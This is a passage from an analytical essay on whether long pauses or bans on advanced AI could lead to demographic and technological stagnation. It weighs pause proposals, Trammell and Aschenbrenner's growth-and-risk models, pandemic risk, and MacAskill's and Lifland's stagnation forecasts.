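Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also favour enhancement, but as a way to make superintelligence safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice their own errors reliably enough to work out how to build a safe one. They call enhancement the most promising of several paths worth trying after a shutdown of AI, but admit they are very uncertain it would work. A companion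 page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that having many more very clever people would speed up science and medicine, which would leave less reason to rush AI.

*FAQ*, an essay on selecting or editing the genes of embryos, gives the usual objection that even brilliant children born today would barely have begun to contribute when AI arrived in a decade or two. This objection is strong if AI companies keep racing, but it has little force under a long ban, because stagnation from a falling population would take more than a century and the children would have time to grow up.

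A bigger difficulty is that the improvement would have to be repeated. Enhancement would have to supply the same 4% a year, which amounts to a factor of 3.3 over a thirty-year generation, and the next generation would have to improve by the same factor again. One such increase is at least imaginable, but ten in a row would require researchers more than 100,000 times as productive as today's.

A ban on AI alone would leave enhancement available as a way out of stagnation, but a long reflection that also deferred genetic improvement, one of Ord's examples, would rule out both AI and enhancement.

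### Longer working lives

People could also work for longer. If births fell by 1% a year and researchers worked for sixty years instead of forty, there would be about two-thirds more researchers at any time, because the extra workers would come from older, larger generations. After about fifty more years of falling births, the number of researchers would be back to what it was before careers got longer.

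A cure for ageing would do much more. If every generation were two-thirds the size of the one before it but nobody died, the population would stop shrinking and level off at three times the size of the first generation. The number of researchers could then hold steady, which in Jones's model means slow progress without a limit. But Hanson warns that life extension faces the same deadline as AI, since people have to work out the details and bring down the cost while research is still productive. He also thinks the young innovate more. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the saying that science advances "one funeral at a time", and mistaken ideas might last longer if few scientists died.

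None of these ways to avoid stagnation would be as effective as machines that can do a researcher's whole job and multiply as fast as factories can build computers. Together, though, they could plausibly postpone it by a century or more, and most would remain legal under the AI restrictions people have proposed.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposal is the shortest of the prominent ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, while promising that "Progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for a law. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

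Under one of his principles, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The rule would not prevent a biologist from using the model in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

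Lifland estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, but even a delay ten times as long as the longest of them would last only about four years.

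Lifland considers this far too little. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and he thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Such a slowdown would still end before the world's population had fallen much, if at all. The part of Amodei's proposal most likely to produce a longer delay would let a government agency extend the wait "substantially".

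### Limits without a date

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, but still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't.

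It has no fixed length either, since each limit would last until developers met a condition. It might delay nothing if they solved the safety problems quickly, or last fifty years if they made no progress in that time and companies kept to the limit.

But a limit on AI set relative to human ability could still allow an escape from stagnation. Growth in the formula requires more researchers, and they don't have to be superhuman. Millions of copies of an AI as able as a good human scientist would be enough. The first limit might be set below that level, however, because OpenAI wants it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a stagnant society, human abilities might also stop growing, and then only better safety methods would justify loosening the limits.

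### A treaty of unlimited duration

In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose the longest and broadest restriction. Their treaty would ban superintelligence and, under Article I, any activity that materially advances toward it. Article XV gives the treaty "unlimited duration". They present the draft as an illustration for diplomats to improve on.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, has published a closely related proposed agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as many. The agreement explicitly permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and the summary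 lists no ban on running existing models.

The agreement would still affect technology outside AI. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move them to monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and how to make them. Since manufacturers use many of the same methods for other chips, computing in general would probably improve more slowly, and so would the fields that depend on it. That would noticeably slow growth, but it would be well short of a halt.

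### Would any of them last into a stagnation?

The two forecasts have the world's population peaking between 2056 and the mid-2080s. If growth falls below a tenth of a percent about 120 years after the peak, as in Jones's example, a treaty signed in 2027 would have to last roughly 150 to 180 years to be in force when demographic stagnation set in. Of the three proposals, only the treaty is designed to last that long. Amodei's wait would end hundreds of times sooner.

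Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If the plan is to wait for researchers with enhanced intelligence, children born in the 2030s could start work in the 2050s and might need a few decades to solve the alignment problem. Superintelligence could then arrive around the time the UN projects world population will peak, before the number of researchers had fallen far.

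Treaties without an end date also tend to end. *Article XV* gives the example of a 1987 treaty of unlimited duration in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's proposal, concedes that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI would weaken it.

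Institutional stagnation could matter sooner, because a pause can gain defenders and outlast its purpose within ten to thirty years. MIRI's agreement provides for a review every three years, which should help. But the United States and China would both have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could keep the ban in place after the other thought it was safe to lift.

Leaving would not restore a country's freedom to build AI either. Under *Article XV*, a state can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Other countries could still act against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These rules make sense if superintelligence would kill everyone, since a single defector could be fatal. But they also remove the kind of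 outside rival that ended Japan's restrictions, so if the ban were no longer needed, the countries inside it would have to recognise this and agree to end it.

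## Why might a stagnant civilization be in more danger than a growing one?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the most developed case that a long halt to technological development would be dangerous. They argue that people who stop developing technology can never get past the dangers they have already created, while people who continue might. If the world were already safe, a ban that outlasted its purpose would waste wealth and time but would not endanger people.

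### Why a constant risk is eventually fatal

Let δ be the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only the catastrophes that people cause, and they write the chance of surviving until time t as

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the cumulative risk. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, a risk of 1 leaves 37%, and a risk of 3 leaves 5%.

If the hazard rate δ never changes, the cumulative hazard over t years is δt. This grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Halving the hazard rate only doubles the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to any given level.

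Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate, the yearly risk of a catastrophe, falls fast enough that the cumulative risk over all future years is finite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year. The cumulative risk is then 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which leaves about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the rate instead halves each time the elapsed time doubles, every doubling adds the same amount of risk, so the cumulative risk is infinite.

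Catastrophe is certain only if stagnation never ends. If stagnation lasts T years at hazard rate δ, and is followed by the same future that people would otherwise have had, it multiplies the chance of long-run survival by e^(−δT), which may be very close to one. Asteroids, for example, would eventually destroy a civilization that could never deflect them, but the average wait would be hundreds of thousands of years.

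### Crossing the same dangers faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner next suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous, for instance because people can engineer viruses but can't yet make vaccines quickly. Growth carries humanity through every level in order, and the time it spends near each one is inversely proportional to the speed of progress. Cumulative risk is therefore

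∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Crossing a dangerous range faster lowers cumulative risk if the annual risk stays the same, because humanity is exposed for fewer years. If the crossing takes 100 years at an average risk of 0.2% a year, it adds 0.2 to cumulative risk, and humanity has an 82% chance of getting through. At twice the speed, the crossing takes 50 years and adds 0.1, so the chance is 90%.

Accelerating technological progress can't raise cumulative risk, though people living through it might not feel safer, because the most dangerous years would arrive sooner. If cumulative risk is finite, acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, although a permanent acceleration might make the total finite. Stagnation is the opposite extreme, in which technology stops advancing and humanity stays at one level of danger.

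The proof is correct, but it assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of research as a whole. The proof also gives no reason to expect later levels of technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need a separate argument for that, about what people do when they become rich.

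### Why richer societies might buy more safety

People can give up some consumption for safety, by banning a risky way of making something or paying for a system that detects new diseases. Let x be the share of possible consumption that they keep. In the model, the hazard rate is

δ = cA^a x^b,

where a and c are positive and b is greater than both a and 1. If people keep consuming everything they can, new technology makes the world more dangerous. But because b is greater than a, they can make it safer by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on protection.

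How much a society spends on protection depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to it. Economists measure this with a number called γ, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate. At that value, giving up 1% of consumption reduces a society's wellbeing by half as much once it is four times as rich. Survival is worth at least as much to it as before, so it spends more on protection. If γ were 1 or less, the hazard rate would not fall fast enough, and catastrophe would be certain even under the best policy.

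In the model, a poor society accepts new dangers along with new wealth, and the hazard rate rises. Once the society is rich enough to pay for safety, the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. The curve doesn't require anyone to care much about the distant future, since the planner in their example discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year.

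Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example begins in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. They set the hazard rate to about 0.1% a year today and chose other values so that it peaks around the middle of this century. With these values, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points. A hundred-year halt at today's level would lower it from 65% to 59%, and a thousand-year halt would lower it to 24%.

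Very slow growth can be as dangerous as none. With the same values, doubling technology eventually lowers the hazard rate by only 13%. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, cumulative risk is finite only when k is greater than 5. In Jones's model with a constant population, technology grows roughly as the cube root of time, so k is about a third. Possible consumption would grow somewhat faster than technology, because people would also accumulate machines and buildings, but still far too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example were accurate, a population that stopped growing would be doomed in the long run, though perhaps only after many thousands of years.

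Clancy, whose own study of risky science comes later in this section, collects evidence that rich countries have been turning towards safety for decades. Health has taken a growing share of their spending and research, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules in America has risen sharply since 1970. This supports the model's general idea, but most of that spending protects the people who pay for it. A country that pays to prevent a global pandemic protects everyone else too, so each government has a reason to leave the expense to others.

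Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, makes this point in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He adds that unborn people can't pay for their own protection, and that companies profit more from powerful technology than from safeguards. He cites Jones's calculation that even people who cared nothing for future generations should spend more than 8% of GDP on reducing the existential risk from AI. Ord put worldwide spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates what people sacrifice for safety, because it leaves out everything that regulation prevents them from producing, but the gap between Ord's estimate and Jones's figure is still enormous.

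Rivalry between states is another problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, a commenter objected that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and will keep doing so however rich they become. Wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety, but the United States and the Soviet Union were among the most powerful countries in history when they built their largest nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe, lasting policy failure could reverse their result. The rigid institutions Olson described would make such a failure more likely.

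### Danger from new experiments

Stagnation looks better if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying the world. The total risk is 9.6% whether scientists perform them over ten years or a hundred, but stopping after the third lowers it to 3%. Jones used this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, in which it can be best to stop at some level of technology.

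Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk and halves the time, so the total risk doubles. That could happen if hurried laboratories checked each other's work less carefully. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by about 30%. In all three cases a complete halt is safest, because it eliminates the risk from experiments.

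With good policy, faster progress can lower the risk even when ζ is above 1. A city that monitors its sewage for new viruses can detect an escape from any laboratory, and the monitoring costs the same whether one laboratory is working or ten. With the values in the earlier example, once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, faster progress lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the formula exaggerates this effect. Every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so ten cost ten times as much to equip as one.

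The real world has both kinds of danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) shifted their focus to the rate of growth that minimises the total. They now conclude that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". They add that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", in a passage of the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

A simple calculation shows why. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today's. Existing dangers add a risk of s each year, and new experiments add kv², so hurrying makes them disproportionately dangerous. The time needed to reach a safe level of technology is proportional to 1/v, which makes the total risk proportional to

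s/v + kv.

The total risk is smallest when v = √(s/k), where v is the speed of technological progress relative to today's, s is the present risk from existing dangers, and k is the present risk from new experiments. If the two risks are equal, the present speed is the safest. If existing dangers are only a quarter as risky as new experiments, the safest speed is half the present one. The safest speed is zero only if existing dangers disappear.

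2PM concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". This is true of a permanent freeze, but the same calculation can justify a large slowdown. The calculation also assumes that a safe level of technology exists and that people will reach it if they continue. If one necessary experiment is extremely dangerous and existing risks are small, people may do better to put it off for a very long time.

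### Safety that improves on its own

Growth can also raise the total if protection improves at a pace that faster technology does not affect. Diplomacy might work this way, or a slow change in moral attitudes towards war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is Ap, where p measures how exposed people remain to the dangers of technology. It falls with time according to

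p = 1/(1 + t)².

Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. The cumulative risk is therefore

∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt,

which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters.

| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
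| k = 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

In this case, stagnation is the safest course, and accelerating from just below k = 1 to just above it removes any remaining chance of survival. Constant technology doesn't produce a constant hazard rate, because people keep becoming safer.

The example suits a pause on one technology better than general stagnation. During a pause on AI, researchers could keep working on how to control it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that does this. A pause stops the danger from training new models only while it lasts, and the danger from existing models continues. The lasting benefit comes from safety research, which protects people from every later model. In the paper's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. If the company first devotes all its computing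 power to safety, and safety research is just productive enough for the plan to succeed, the chance falls to 8%, and the delay is no more than a year. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

A stagnant society would be much less able to use its time this way. Improving vaccines, disarmament verification and AI control requires research, which would be slowing. Treaties and habits of cooperation could still improve without new technology, and they matter a great deal for reducing the danger from nuclear weapons. But they would probably also be harder to achieve in a society where interest groups can block most changes.

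### Faster science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether people should want science to go faster if it will soon allow terrorists to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Faster science would bring that danger forward, but it might not speed up the defences. Those might come from AI, which companies are developing largely outside the universities that public science funding supports.

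He compared the harm with the historical benefits of science. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Leaving aside disasters that end civilization, faster science is still worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people every year, or about 12 million people at today's population.

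Clancy judged how likely such harm is using forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. Half were superforecasters, who had good records on short-term questions, and half were subject experts. The typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the typical expert gave about 10%. Both forecasts imply average death rates far below 0.15% a year.

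Extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculated that the experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction was 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, people should not speed up science if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present wellbeing. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who placed an extremely high value on the distant future would object to faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but neither group has, or could have, a record of predicting human extinction.

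The danger to a stagnant world depends largely on whether stagnation begins before or after these weapons become possible. If it begins before, people may avoid them for as long as it lasts. Leigh's lecture suggests it is already late for that. Researchers have made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered DNA fragments in roughly six months for about $100,000. A world that stagnated now would keep that ability and might never develop a reliable defence.

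Holding back AI alone would reverse Clancy's example. Biology would continue to advance, but the defences he hopes to get from AI would arrive late or not at all. But Leigh warns that AI also helps attackers, since language models explain specialist knowledge and other programs help design pathogens. A ban on better AI would therefore remove some of both the danger and the protection, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

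In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could separate useful technology from harmful technology at all. Clancy quotes his view that attempts to keep military science apart from the rest succeed for "perhaps half a decade", and replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. That reply is a good defence of a short, targeted delay, but von Neumann's doubt is a much stronger objection to a ban that must last for centuries.

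### Is the time of perils real?

The argument that growth leads to safety depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it, and many people who worry about existential risk accept it, but the philosopher David Thorstad thinks it is probably false. Thorstad (2022) shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. The future is worth vastly more only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low.

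Both conditions affect how dangerous stagnation is. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a dangerous period of two centuries and an 11% chance of surviving one of ten, so stagnation does great harm if it lengthens that period. But if no safe period follows, the main reason to hurry disappears.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept that others had assumed the hypothesis without defending it. In slides for a January 2025 conference, they called it "A claim defended surprisingly little, for its importance!" They defend it with the Kuznets curve. Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's earlier version the best argument for the hypothesis, according to *High risk, low reward*, a summary of Thorstad's work. But he objected that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying dangers come from technology. In the current model, risk rises with technology itself,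 which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

It answers that objection, but the larger one remains. The model shows that a time of perils is possible if people respond sensibly to danger and protection becomes affordable, but not that either condition holds. If b were no greater than a, people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption to almost nothing, and we can't determine a or b for existential risk from historical data.

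Trammell and Aschenbrenner have another reply, which doesn't depend on evidence about the future. If the risk never falls close to zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so growth can't make it more likely. People who care only about whether humanity survives forever should therefore act as if the time of perils were real. The reasoning is valid, but most people also care when the catastrophe happens. If growth permanently raised the hazard rate to 1% a year and stagnation held it at 0.1%, the expected wait for catastrophe would be a hundred years with growth and a thousand with stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy in this way.

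A different defence of the hypothesis treats superintelligence as a transition risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, argues that people who survive its arrival don't face the same risk again every century. If superintelligence also ended the other dangers, as McAleese assumes, total risk would fall sharply, but a society that has decided not to build it would gain little from this.

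The tournament also provides a little evidence. The experts' forecasts imply that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity will be about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, then only about 0.05% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' figures hardly fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. These rates are crudely calculated by subtracting one group median from another. At most, they suggest that some informed people expect the danger from engineered pandemics to peak within a few decades, in a world that continues to develop.

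### A thousand years of stagnation

The future is so uncertain that it helps to consider a narrower case. If technology stood still for exactly a thousand years and the hazard rate stayed constant, the probability of an existential catastrophe in that time could be anywhere from almost negligible to more than half.

| Hazard rate | Dangers that could produce it | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 years |
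|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 0.1% |
| 0.1% a century | Mainly nuclear war or extreme climate change | 1% |
| 1% a century | The same, with a moderate risk from engineered pandemics | 10% |
| 0.1% a year | A high risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers | 63% |

The natural rate is an upper bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. It is close to Ord's estimate. Even ten thousand years at this rate would carry a risk of only about 1%.

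The range of 0.1% to 1% a century is a moderate assumption about human-made dangers if AI takeover is left out, as it should be for a world that has held AI back. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The range is optimistic by his standards, because even its upper end is less than a third of his figure for engineered pandemics alone.

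A rate of 0.1% a year amounts to 9.5% per century. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed this rate in his 2007 review of climate change to weigh the interests of future people. He did not derive it from a study of particular dangers. Ord's estimates for human-made dangers other than AI add up to nearly the same risk, about 9% per century. But more than half of that comes from dangers he labelled "unforeseen" or "other", many of which would need technology that a stagnant world would never invent. Without them, his figures give about 3.6% per century, or a 31% risk over a thousand years. Ord also allowed for future progress in biology when he estimated the risk from pandemics, so even 31% may be too high for a world where technology stopped advancing today.

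Three of the four rates in the table depend on human-made dangers, and engineered pandemics account for most of the disagreement between them. If a pandemic could kill nearly everyone but not everyone, the lower figures are more plausible, since scattered survivors might rebuild. At every rate, a terrible disaster short of existential catastrophe would be much more likely than an existential one.

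Uncertainty about the hazard rate also makes long survival more likely than it would be at the average rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001% a year. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 37% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, for an average of 68%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 60%.

The assumption of a constant hazard rate probably matters even more. People with static technology could still dismantle warheads, build shelters and stockpile protective equipment. If they halved the rate every 200 years, starting from 0.1% a year, the risk over the millennium would be 24% instead of 63%. They could also raise the rate by letting old treaties lapse. Over a thousand years, politics could change it many times.

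### Would decline remove the dangerous technology too?

Decline would make some weapons harder to produce. Terrorists carried out 33 recorded attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 and killed nine people, according to figures in Leigh's lecture. Many wanted to kill far more but lacked the skill. If laboratories closed and companies stopped selling synthetic DNA, biological weapons would become harder to make again. Nuclear weapons also need maintenance, partly because many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years.

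In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the effect of technological decline on risk depends on when the decline begins. Before the peak in risk, people spend nothing on safety, so a 20% fall in technology lowers the hazard rate by 20%. After the peak, the same fall raises it by about 5%, because poorer people cut back on protection faster than the danger falls. If risk peaks around the middle of this century, a decline that followed the expected peak in population would at first increase risk.

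A declining civilization would not lose technologies in the order it invented them. North Korea built nuclear weapons while it was one of the poorest countries in the world, and an isolated group could preserve a deadly virus in a freezer long after most hospitals had closed. A weapon remains a danger as long as any capable group keeps it, but defence weakens much sooner, because detecting and containing a pandemic requires working laboratories and health services in many countries at once. The early part of a decline could therefore be more dangerous than a plateau, even if a deep decline eventually made the world safer from human-made threats.

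The danger would return if civilization recovered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that takes the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would again have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century. If this happened often enough, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

Suppose a decline and recovery together take 400 years, at an average hazard rate of 0.05% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18%, compared with 33% for 400 years on a plateau at 0.1%. Decline is safer than the plateau in this example, but people end up where they started and still have to cross the dangerous levels of technology ahead. A recovering society that kept its libraries might manage the second crossing better than the first, because it would know about nuclear weapons and engineered viruses before it could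 build them, but the libraries would also help anyone who wanted to build them sooner.

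## How likely is a long stagnation, and how long would it last?

A thousand years of stagnation could be very dangerous, but it may be very unlikely. The best-known estimates of the chance that stagnation sets in this century are 35% and 5%. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about how likely transformative AI is. The estimates are much closer for a civilization that has decided to hold AI back.

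### Two estimates from 2022

In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill divides the possible courses of the world economy up to 2100 into four.

| Course of the world economy to 2100 | MacAskill's probability |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, "tending towards stagnation" | 35% |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

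He is extremely uncertain about these figures. He says only that each probability lies between 10% and 50%, and he expected to disagree with some of his numbers by the time the book came out.

Lifland answered that 35% was far too high and gave 5%. He also collected forecasts from five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, which ranged from 1% to 10% and combined to 5%. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's figure is not fully independent of his. The members were also unusually inclined to expect powerful AI. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism when they discussed a report on power-seeking AI, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that such systems would disempower humanity by 2070 (Samotsvety, 2022).

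None of these forecasts defines stagnation precisely. MacAskill's category seems to include any growth rate below 2%, so it would cover a century of 1.5% growth, in which the world economy would more than quadruple. It also refers to total output, so if output per person grew by 1.5% a year while the population shrank by 0.5%, total output would grow by only 1% and the world would be "tending towards stagnation" while people became richer. Lifland took the category to mean a slowdown without a global catastrophe, but he noticed that the book elsewhere treats repeated catastrophes as one way for stagnation to last. Even on MacAskill's view, the chance of stagnation in the strict sense, with growth of about 0.1% a year or less, must be lower than 35%.

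### Where the gap comes from

Lifland inferred that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33% chance of arriving this century, by adding MacAskill's 30% for faster growth to his separate 3% for an AI takeover. Lifland's own figure was 80%. If transformative AI rules out stagnation, MacAskill's 35% chance of stagnation must fall entirely within the 67% of cases where such AI doesn't arrive. The chance of stagnation in those cases is then 35/67, or 52%. For Lifland, who gave stagnation a 5% chance, the same calculation gives 5/20, or 25%.

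The table shows what happens when the two men swap assumptions.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | If 52% of futures without it stagnate | If 25% of futures without it stagnate |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (MacAskill) | 35% | 17% |
| 80% (Lifland) | 10% | 5% |

If MacAskill shared Lifland's view of AI, his estimate of the chance of stagnation would fall from 35% to 10%. Lifland's own estimate is half that because he has greater hopes for cloning and genetic enhancement and estimates a smaller fall in research productivity.

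The 52% is inferred, since MacAskill did not publish a conditional estimate. Leaving out futures in which a catastrophe kills billions would raise it to 35/60, or 58%. In his endnotes, he also treats a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 as at least plausible. If he had applied that figure to the whole century, and such AI always prevented stagnation, the conditional chance would have been 70%.

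Very capable AI might not prevent stagnation. Transformative AI would by definition, because the term refers to its effect on the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, but gave a one in ten chance that growth would be 1% or less. Some of Lifland's 80% may therefore belong to futures where AI is very capable but growth is slow.

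### If people hold transformative AI back

For a long deferral, the relevant probability is the chance of stagnation if transformative AI does not arrive. On the estimates above, that chance is between 25% and 52%, rather than 5% to 35%.

Progress in AI since 2022 has made this distinction more important. Suppose MacAskill and Lifland both now gave transformative AI a 95% chance of arriving this century if nobody stopped it. MacAskill's overall estimate of stagnation would fall from 35% to under 3%, and Lifland's from 5% to just over 1%. Their overall estimates would be close, but they could still disagree by a factor of two about the chance of stagnation if such AI were banned until 2100. The success of AI is little evidence of how the economy would do without it. A ban would also add more to the estimated risk than before. In 2022, a ban would have raised MacAskill's estimate from 35% to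 52%, and now it would raise it from about 3% to 52%.

The same progress probably lowers the conditional estimates a little. Most proposals would let people keep the AI systems they already have, which are much better at research than the systems of 2022. But as in the earlier example of a fixed number of machine researchers, existing systems would only delay stagnation unless people kept adding more of them.

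Another difficulty is that forecasters who imagine a century without transformative AI usually assume it proved too hard to build. A world that could build it and chose not to might do better, because it would probably have excellent AI tools just below the permitted limit. It might also do worse, because a public determined enough to hold AI back for a century might also reject genetic enhancement and other new technology.

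In 100 possible futures that match Lifland's estimates, transformative AI never arrives in 20, and 5 of those 20 stagnate. A ban would also prevent it in the other 80, and the forecasts don't directly cover how many of those would then stagnate. If 10% of those 80 did, the total would be 13 futures out of 100. If 40% did, it would be 37. Someone who accepts all of Lifland's figures could therefore put the chance of stagnation under a ban well below or well above 25%.

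The ban would also have to last. A pause from 2027 to 2047 would leave more than fifty years for transformative AI to arrive before 2100. For a pause of that length, the overall estimates are a better guide than the conditional ones, provided it ends on schedule.

### Forecasts made since then

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, MacAskill said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had previously been sceptical that the present was an especially important time, partly because the pace of progress had been so steady for a century. But when he informally compared that way of thinking with predictions based on underlying trends, such as the falling cost of solar power and the growing scale of AI systems, the trend-based predictions had done better. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many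 of his new views.

His 35% estimate therefore reflects a view he no longer holds. His remarks about a world without AI are closer to his earlier view. He told 80,000 Hours that, without AI, he did not expect technology to advance as much by 2125 as it has since 1925. He was forecasting slower progress, which could still be far from stagnation.

Other forecasters have also come to expect more from AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the same people's forecasts of AI's importance in the first and eighth rounds of a panel. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

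Economists expect less dramatic effects. In the survey Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist and the median superforecaster both expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 3%. Two other long-range forecasts for the same years are 1.3% and 1.6%. Even the lowest of these is thirteen times the 0.1% that counts as stagnation.

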